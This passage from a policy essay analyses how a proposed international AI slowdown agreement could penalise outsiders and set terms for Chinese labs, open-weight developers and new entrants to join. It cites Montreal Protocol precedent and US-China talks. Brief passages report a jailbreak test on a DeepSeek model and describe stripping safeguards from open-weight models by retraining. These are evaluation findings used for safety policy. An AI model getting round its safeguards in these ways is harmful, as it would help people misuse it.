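Chip controls do reach these developers before publication, because training a model takes chips. Once the model is public, members can target only the companies that run it for others. A law could forbid large cloud companies to host a model that had not passed the required tests, which would keep it away from most business customers. But the law would not stop a hacker from running the model on rented chips in a country outside the agreement. Members could therefore use such a rule to limit their competitive loss, but they shouldn't rely on it to prevent misuse.

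The problem may shrink if Chinese labs publish fewer of their best models, as Anthropic expects. Conditions on sale would have more effect on a lab that sells access, because it has customers and revenue to lose, and officials can block its service or fine it.

### Retaliation

Outsiders can punish members too. Beijing denounced the three chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it has gone further in the past. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that factories worldwide need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, both governments suspended those measures for a year.

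Retaliation made Washington give up a control within weeks, so drafters can't assume that a penalty will last as long as the agreement does. They can make it more likely to last by choosing measures that members would want anyway. Europe, for example, has its own reasons to test models sold to Europeans, and a threat from Beijing or Washington would have to outweigh them. Members should also apply the same rule to themselves, as MARPOL's members do, because a rule that exempts domestic companies looks like protectionism and invites similar measures in return.

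The risk is highest for measures aimed at one country. The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but an escalating trade dispute could close it. Anthropic argues that talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. The events of 2025 only partly support this, because pressure led both governments to negotiate, but over trade, and neither asked the other to slow its AI developers.

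### Faster Chinese chipmaking

The strongest argument against the bills, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to build scale and improve its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the argument to House members on 1 December, but he also conceded that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China.

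Anthropic replies that China began its major programs to build a domestic chip industry years before the export controls. Despite those programs, Chinese chipmakers can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese technology company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the concern that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

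The first part of that reply is weaker than it looks, because the controls could have sped up programs that already existed. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips have an obvious reason to help Huawei improve. The projection that Huawei will make only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027 is better evidence, because it implies that even rapid growth would leave Huawei far behind for several years.

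How much the objection matters depends on how long members need the lead. Chips that China might make in the 2030s are almost irrelevant to an agreement meant to gain two years. If the agreement is meant to last a decade, the controls could strengthen the outsider they were supposed to hold back, and members would do better to use the intervening years to bring it into the agreement.

Leaks in the export controls are a more immediate problem. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent reports of smuggling and loopholes suggested that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. If so, the controls reduce Nvidia's sales but slow Chinese labs less than the official rules imply. That is a reason to verify where chips are before relying on the extra months of lead.

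### Rules that shield incumbents

Any penalty on outsiders also protects members from competition, and critics of Anthropic's proposals suspect that this is the purpose. Karpf points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently ahead of its competitors.

The tobacco settlement gives them some support. On the day it was signed, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, more than twice the per-pack deposit that outsiders would have to make in 1999. The escrow laws made it less likely that cheaper rivals would force those prices back down. Smokers paid for much of the settlement, and the four companies kept most of the market.

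Drafters can limit this by penalizing conduct instead of non-membership. The Montreal Protocol is a good model because it exempted non-parties that met its limits. A startup that waits 60 days and lets testers in should pay no deposit and face no ban, even if it never signs the agreement. Cohere could then refuse to endorse limits it had no part in writing and still sell its models on the same terms as Google.

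A deposit based on sales also burdens large and small developers equally, while the fixed cost of an audit is harder on small ones. Members should face a penalty too if they use the rules to raise prices or exclude a rival. A court or regulator should decide whether an outsider has broken the limits.

Even a well-drafted penalty can keep out a competitor that is no threat. Anthropic's essay reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. There would be a real safety reason to exclude that DeepSeek model, but a rule excluding every model from developers that hadn't published an evaluation would also keep out small,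 weak models whose makers never had a reason to test them. The trigger should therefore be the model's measured capability.

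## Setting terms on which outsiders can join

Penalties have little effect on an outsider that sells mostly at home or gives its models away, but members can also make joining worthwhile. They can do this through the terms of accession, which are the conditions for joining an agreement after others have drawn it up.

In the ten-developer game with eight members and a competitive loss of 0.5, a ninth developer would still need a payment of at least 7 to break even by joining. If it joined, each existing member's payoff would rise from 3.5 to 5, a total gain of 12. The eight members could pay the newcomer 7, or 0.875 each, and still be better off.

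The newcomer would then have 12 while the members had about 4.1 each, so every member would wish it had stayed out and waited to be paid. This is why Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments work only if some countries can commit themselves. Tying the payment to something a member can't arrange for itself avoids this problem.

### What China and India got for joining the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol already made joining easier for poor countries. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay every cut by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled gases per person a year. The United States was using more than a kilogram per person. A rich member could not qualify for the delay by leaving and rejoining.

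The ceiling was generous. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have gone up to roughly 330,000 tonnes a year and India to roughly 250,000, together about half of what the world used in 1986. Both countries used little at the time but expected to put refrigerators in many homes. Winning them over was much cheaper before they built the factories.

They stayed out anyway, because the 1987 terms gave them time but no money. Substitutes cost more, and companies in rich countries held many of the patents. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to finance an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The American share was about a quarter, or at most $60 million over three years, for a treaty that the US Environmental Protection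 Agency valued at more than a trillion dollars.

Several smaller terms mattered too. The fund paid only the extra cost of doing without the gases, not the cost of a whole factory. Seven developing and seven industrial countries ran it, and a vote passed only with a majority in each group. If a developing country couldn't comply because it hadn't received the money or technology, it could notify the others, who then couldn't start proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case.

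The ten years also ran from the protocol's own dates, so countries gained no extra time by joining late. Developing countries had to freeze their use of the main gases in July 1999 and end it by 2010, whether they had joined in 1989 or 1998.

The trade bans also encouraged countries to join, so it is hard to say how much the fund contributed. Joining did not guarantee compliance either. China closed its last plants for these gases in 2007, ahead of schedule, but in 2019 scientists traced much of an unexpected rise in emissions of one of them, CFC-11, to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

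### What Beijing objected to

Nobody has offered the Chinese labs terms for a slowdown, so the best guide to what Beijing might refuse is its reaction to Amodei's September essay. Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the newspaper said the real aim was to keep Washington dominant through technological barriers and control of the rules.

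The Insider, a Russian outlet summarizing the Washington Post, also cites a magazine article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. He wrote that some countries use talk of national security to keep others from advanced technology. The Insider presents the article as a response to the pacing call, but it came out the same weekend, so he had probably written it earlier.

These complaints are about chips and who writes the rules. The quoted statements include no objection to testing models or waiting before using them. In the same essay, Amodei had asked Washington to seek China's cooperation and to keep advanced chips away from it, and Beijing responded to the second request. Beijing also had no official offer to respond to, because Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend.

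China has also been building a rival governance body, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). KPBS reports that Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among developing countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. An invitation to sign a text written in San Francisco would probably fail for the reason Cohere's chief executive gave.

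### What Chinese companies have already promised

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data, disclose more about their models and pay for safety research. As with the Seoul Commitments, each company judges its own performance, but the Chinese text leaves out Seoul's promise to stop if a risk can't be controlled.

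Chinese law is stricter about releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, and more than 300 services had done so by the spring of 2025. The assessments deal largely with content, especially political content. Still, Chinese labs, unlike American ones, are used to a government that can delay a launch. But the law doesn't restrict a lab's internal use of its own models, which is what a waiting period would limit.

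Zhipu AI also signed the Seoul Commitments. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on its export blacklist, alleging that Zhipu's research helped China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The listing was unrelated to how well Zhipu kept its safety promises, but another Chinese lab deciding whether to sign a safety agreement will notice that signing brought Zhipu no visible benefit with the US government.

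### The incident channel

US and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges during trade consultations in September as candid and constructive. The Washington summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). It did produce a plan for a channel to handle AI incidents, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

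Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements were similar, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese ministry wrote "AI". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking what would count as an incident (a stolen model, a break-in, a market crash) and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

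In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

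So far there is a plan for a hotline, a dialogue and an unwritten understanding about weapons, none of which slows a developer down. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The exchange of testing methods may matter most for whether outsiders can join. A Chinese lab can join an agreement based on measured capability only if both governments trust the same measurement. American testers can currently examine Chinese models because the weights are public, while Chinese testers have no comparable access to Claude or GPT. If the dialogue produced one hacking test that both sides accepted, drafters could build on it. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

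### A British compact for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has offered another route. In September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, he presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It has four guardrails:

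1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the Miami meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

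Every developer in the table of signers near the start has its headquarters in a G20 country, so the forum includes all the governments that matter most. The guardrails are also easy to accept because none of them limits speed. That makes the compact a plausible first agreement for China to join, but a poor substitute for a limit on speed. The Council of Europe's convention set a similarly low bar, since it needed only five ratifications.

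The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations don't bind anyone. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Leaders also don't meet under Britain's chairmanship until November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham said the world couldn't wait that long.

### Restricting chips while inviting China in

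The international step of the plan in Amodei's November essay is for Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His side argues that a longer lead gives members time to be careful and Beijing a reason to negotiate. Chan offers some support, since he thinks Trump is readier to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. But that only explains why Washington is willing to talk, and the argument also requires Beijing to be willing to accept limits.

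From Beijing's point of view, the controls already limit Chinese labs, and their competitor's government imposed them without giving anything in return. Adding an equal speed limit would make things worse. If both sides ran at half speed, Chinese labs would stay about seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

OpenAI's proposed capability limit, by contrast, would let Chinese labs keep going until they reached the members' level, and then everyone would wait there. Beijing should therefore prefer this kind of limit to a uniform slowdown. Amodei, who wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, could accept a tie more easily than a defeat, but he would have to give up the lead he wants to hold. I expect this to be the hardest point in any negotiation.

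Members could offer computing power in exchange. Selling chips is risky because a lab could take delivery and then leave the agreement. Renting is safer because an operator outside China can see how much computing power a lab is using and cut it off the day the lab withdraws. But the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November restricts this kind of remote access, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write it. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, is therefore also closing off the most useful thing he could offer. By the Institute for Progress's figures, doubling the Chinese labs' computing power would shorten the American lead by about three months, so members should offer it only to a lab whose limits already apply.

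The conflict hasn't stopped the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule in the same week that Beijing promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This is only weak evidence that the two policies can coexist, because the talks have required little of either side.

Under two other positions, the United States could act before reaching an agreement with China. Lifland would have it pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If Beijing still seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would produce evidence about China's intentions that nobody has now. But if Chinese labs kept their pace, a seven-month American lead would be gone in seven months,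 and the INF negotiators needed more than two years after talks resumed in 1985. ChinaTalk concludes from the follower effect that American regulation may not need an agreement with China. If so, members can start without China and invite it later, but nobody has yet tested that effect.

### What open-weight developers could promise

An open-weight developer can't recall models it has already published, so the terms can cover only its future releases. Members should therefore try to sign it up before it builds a dangerous model.

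**Testing before publication** is the easiest promise. Testers have to assume that somebody will strip out the safeguards, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, after postponing them for further safety work, it trained copies to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that these copies still fell short of its own "High" threshold.

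**Delay** costs more, but the developer can earn money while it waits. For example, it could sell access to a new model through its own service for 90 days and then publish the weights. Models with published weights now trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, and the delay would widen that gap to seven to ten. Software companies would have three more months to fix the flaws that the model can find, and if testers discovered something alarming, the developer could still withdraw the service.

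**Withholding the strongest models** is a limited sacrifice, since a developer can still publish others. Alibaba has long published many of its Qwen models while selling some of the largest only as a service. A developer could also publish its strongest model but leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and AISI reported that models trained without texts related to biological weapons resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the subject. But the models could still use such information if a user supplied it.

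Open-weight developers have good objections to a rule against publishing the best models. Researchers, small companies and poorer countries depend on free models, and the rule would leave them buying from a few American firms. Companies that sell closed models would also gain from a rule they were helping to write. And if a comparable model is already on the internet, holding back another one doesn't protect anyone.

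A rule could meet the last objection by letting a developer publish anything no more dangerous than what is already public. The rule would also need a fixed ceiling. If each new model could exceed the best published one by 2 points on Epoch's index, five releases would add 10 points, even though each step looked harmless. That is more than the 8-point gap that Epoch measured between open and closed models in the spring. Testers could raise the ceiling when defenses improved. The test should measure hacking and biology, not general ability, so that a good translator or tutor could still be published freely.

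### When duties should start for new entrants

A company that doesn't exist yet can't negotiate, so the agreement has to set out in advance the terms on which new companies can join. The easiest way to avoid overburdening small firms is to make each developer's duties increase with its size.

| Stage | What starts it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Small | nothing | nothing |
| Registered | spending $100 million a year on computing power | name its owners and report planned training runs |
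| Tested | a model within six months of the members' best | admit testers and evaluators, protect its weights |
| Limited | a model within three months of the members' best | observe the waiting period |

The early stage depends on spending because a developer knows its budget before training, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. Spending is a bad basis for the later stages. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $25 million in sixteen months, even if chips got no cheaper, and a fixed spending threshold would miss the later model.

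The spending total should include affiliates and any computing power an investor supplies, as Alphabet does for Discovery Loop. A firm might still keep its models just outside the six-month line to avoid testers. That would be a success for the members unless they fear misuse of models at that level, in which case the line is in the wrong place.

Newcomers can fairly complain that the incumbents reached the frontier without any of these duties. The complaint is strongest against the waiting period, which would slow a firm that is still behind. Members could delay the waiting period until a newcomer caught up, but they would lose more customers to the newcomer in the meantime. The three-month line has the advantage of matching the trigger in Article 9, the sample escalator clause, so a fast newcomer would come under the limits at the point where it would otherwise have loosened them for everyone.

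### The same limits, a grace period or a share in the benefits

These terms can be compared by playing the ten-developer game for ten rounds. Eight developers are members, and a ninth is deciding whether to join. During a grace period, the ninth races as before. The last column gives the penalty per round that members would have to impose on it for staying out.

| Terms for the ninth developer | Its total over ten rounds | Penalty needed to make joining pay |
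|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 120 | |
| Same limits at once | 50 | more than 7 |
| Same limits after three rounds | 71 | more than 4.9 |
| Same limits at once, with benefits worth 3 a round | 80 | more than 4 |
| Limits after three rounds, then benefits worth 3 a round | 92 | more than 2.8 |

A grace period alone never makes joining better than staying out, because it only postpones the loss from joining. But grace periods and benefits both reduce the penalty needed to make joining the better choice. The Montreal Protocol combined grace periods, benefits and penalties.

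**Applying the same limits immediately** suits a rich rival close to the frontier. If Meta had joined in April with a grace period, running at full speed while members ran at half speed, it would have closed its two-month gap in four months.

**A grace period** suits Chinese labs better, but it has to be far shorter than Montreal's ten years. With members at half speed and no follower effect, a six-month grace period would cut a seven-month lead to four months. Members could also set the grace period by how far behind a lab is, as in the table for new entrants. A Chinese lab seven months behind could then run at full speed for about eight months, until it was three months behind, before coming under the same limits as everyone else. It would give up little by signing today. Beijing would surely ask for a smaller distance, or none, but the two sides could bargain over the number, which they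 couldn't do with a demand for an immediate slowdown.

**Access to safety research** is a weak inducement by itself because members want outsiders' models to be safe too. Amodei says that Anthropic publishes safety techniques so that other companies will adopt them. Withholding the research to punish an outsider would raise the risk to everyone. Some safety work also makes models more capable, so members would hesitate to share all of it with a rival that might leave the agreement.

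Members can more easily reserve other benefits for those who join. One is early access to a model that can hack, so that a company can repair its own software. Anthropic gave its partners such access to Mythos. Warnings about specific flaws would be safer to give a Chinese lab than access to the model, which the lab could copy. Members could also offer prompt incident reports, free testing for small firms, and a certificate that lets a developer sell in members' markets without further checks. Richer members could pay for these benefits in proportion to their sales.

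Giving outsiders a vote may matter as much as any of this. Students in the Magdeburg experiment joined more often when they helped set the terms, and the Multilateral Fund gave developing countries half the seats. If the founders alone could change the limits, that would confirm what Cohere and Global Times already suspect.

### A sample accession clause

**Article 10. Joining later**

1. *Right to join.* Any developer may join by written notice. No member may block it or set extra conditions.
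2. *Waiting period.* The waiting period applies to a member once its best model scores as high, on the tests in Annex A, as the best model that any other member was using three months earlier. Testing, security and incident reporting apply as soon as its best model is within six months.
3. *Small developers.* A member that spends less than $100 million a year on computing power, counting its affiliates and any computing power that investors supply, has no duties until its models reach the levels in paragraph 2.
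4. *Published weights.* A member gives the testing bodies a model 90 days before publishing its weights, and may sell access to it in the meantime. It does not publish a model that exceeds the ceiling for hacking or biology in Annex C.
5. *Benefits.* Every member receives incident reports and warnings about software flaws. Members with annual sales below $500 million receive free testing. These benefits end when a member leaves, and a developer that returns waits a year for them.
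6. *Votes.* A change to the limits needs a majority of the founding members and a majority of those that joined later.

Paragraph 2 applies to founders as well, so nobody gains by leaving and coming back. Paragraph 1 takes away a power that founders will want to keep, since they could easily use it to delay a rival's application. A government would still have to lift its own restrictions before a blacklisted lab such as Zhipu could receive all the benefits, which no contract between companies can promise.
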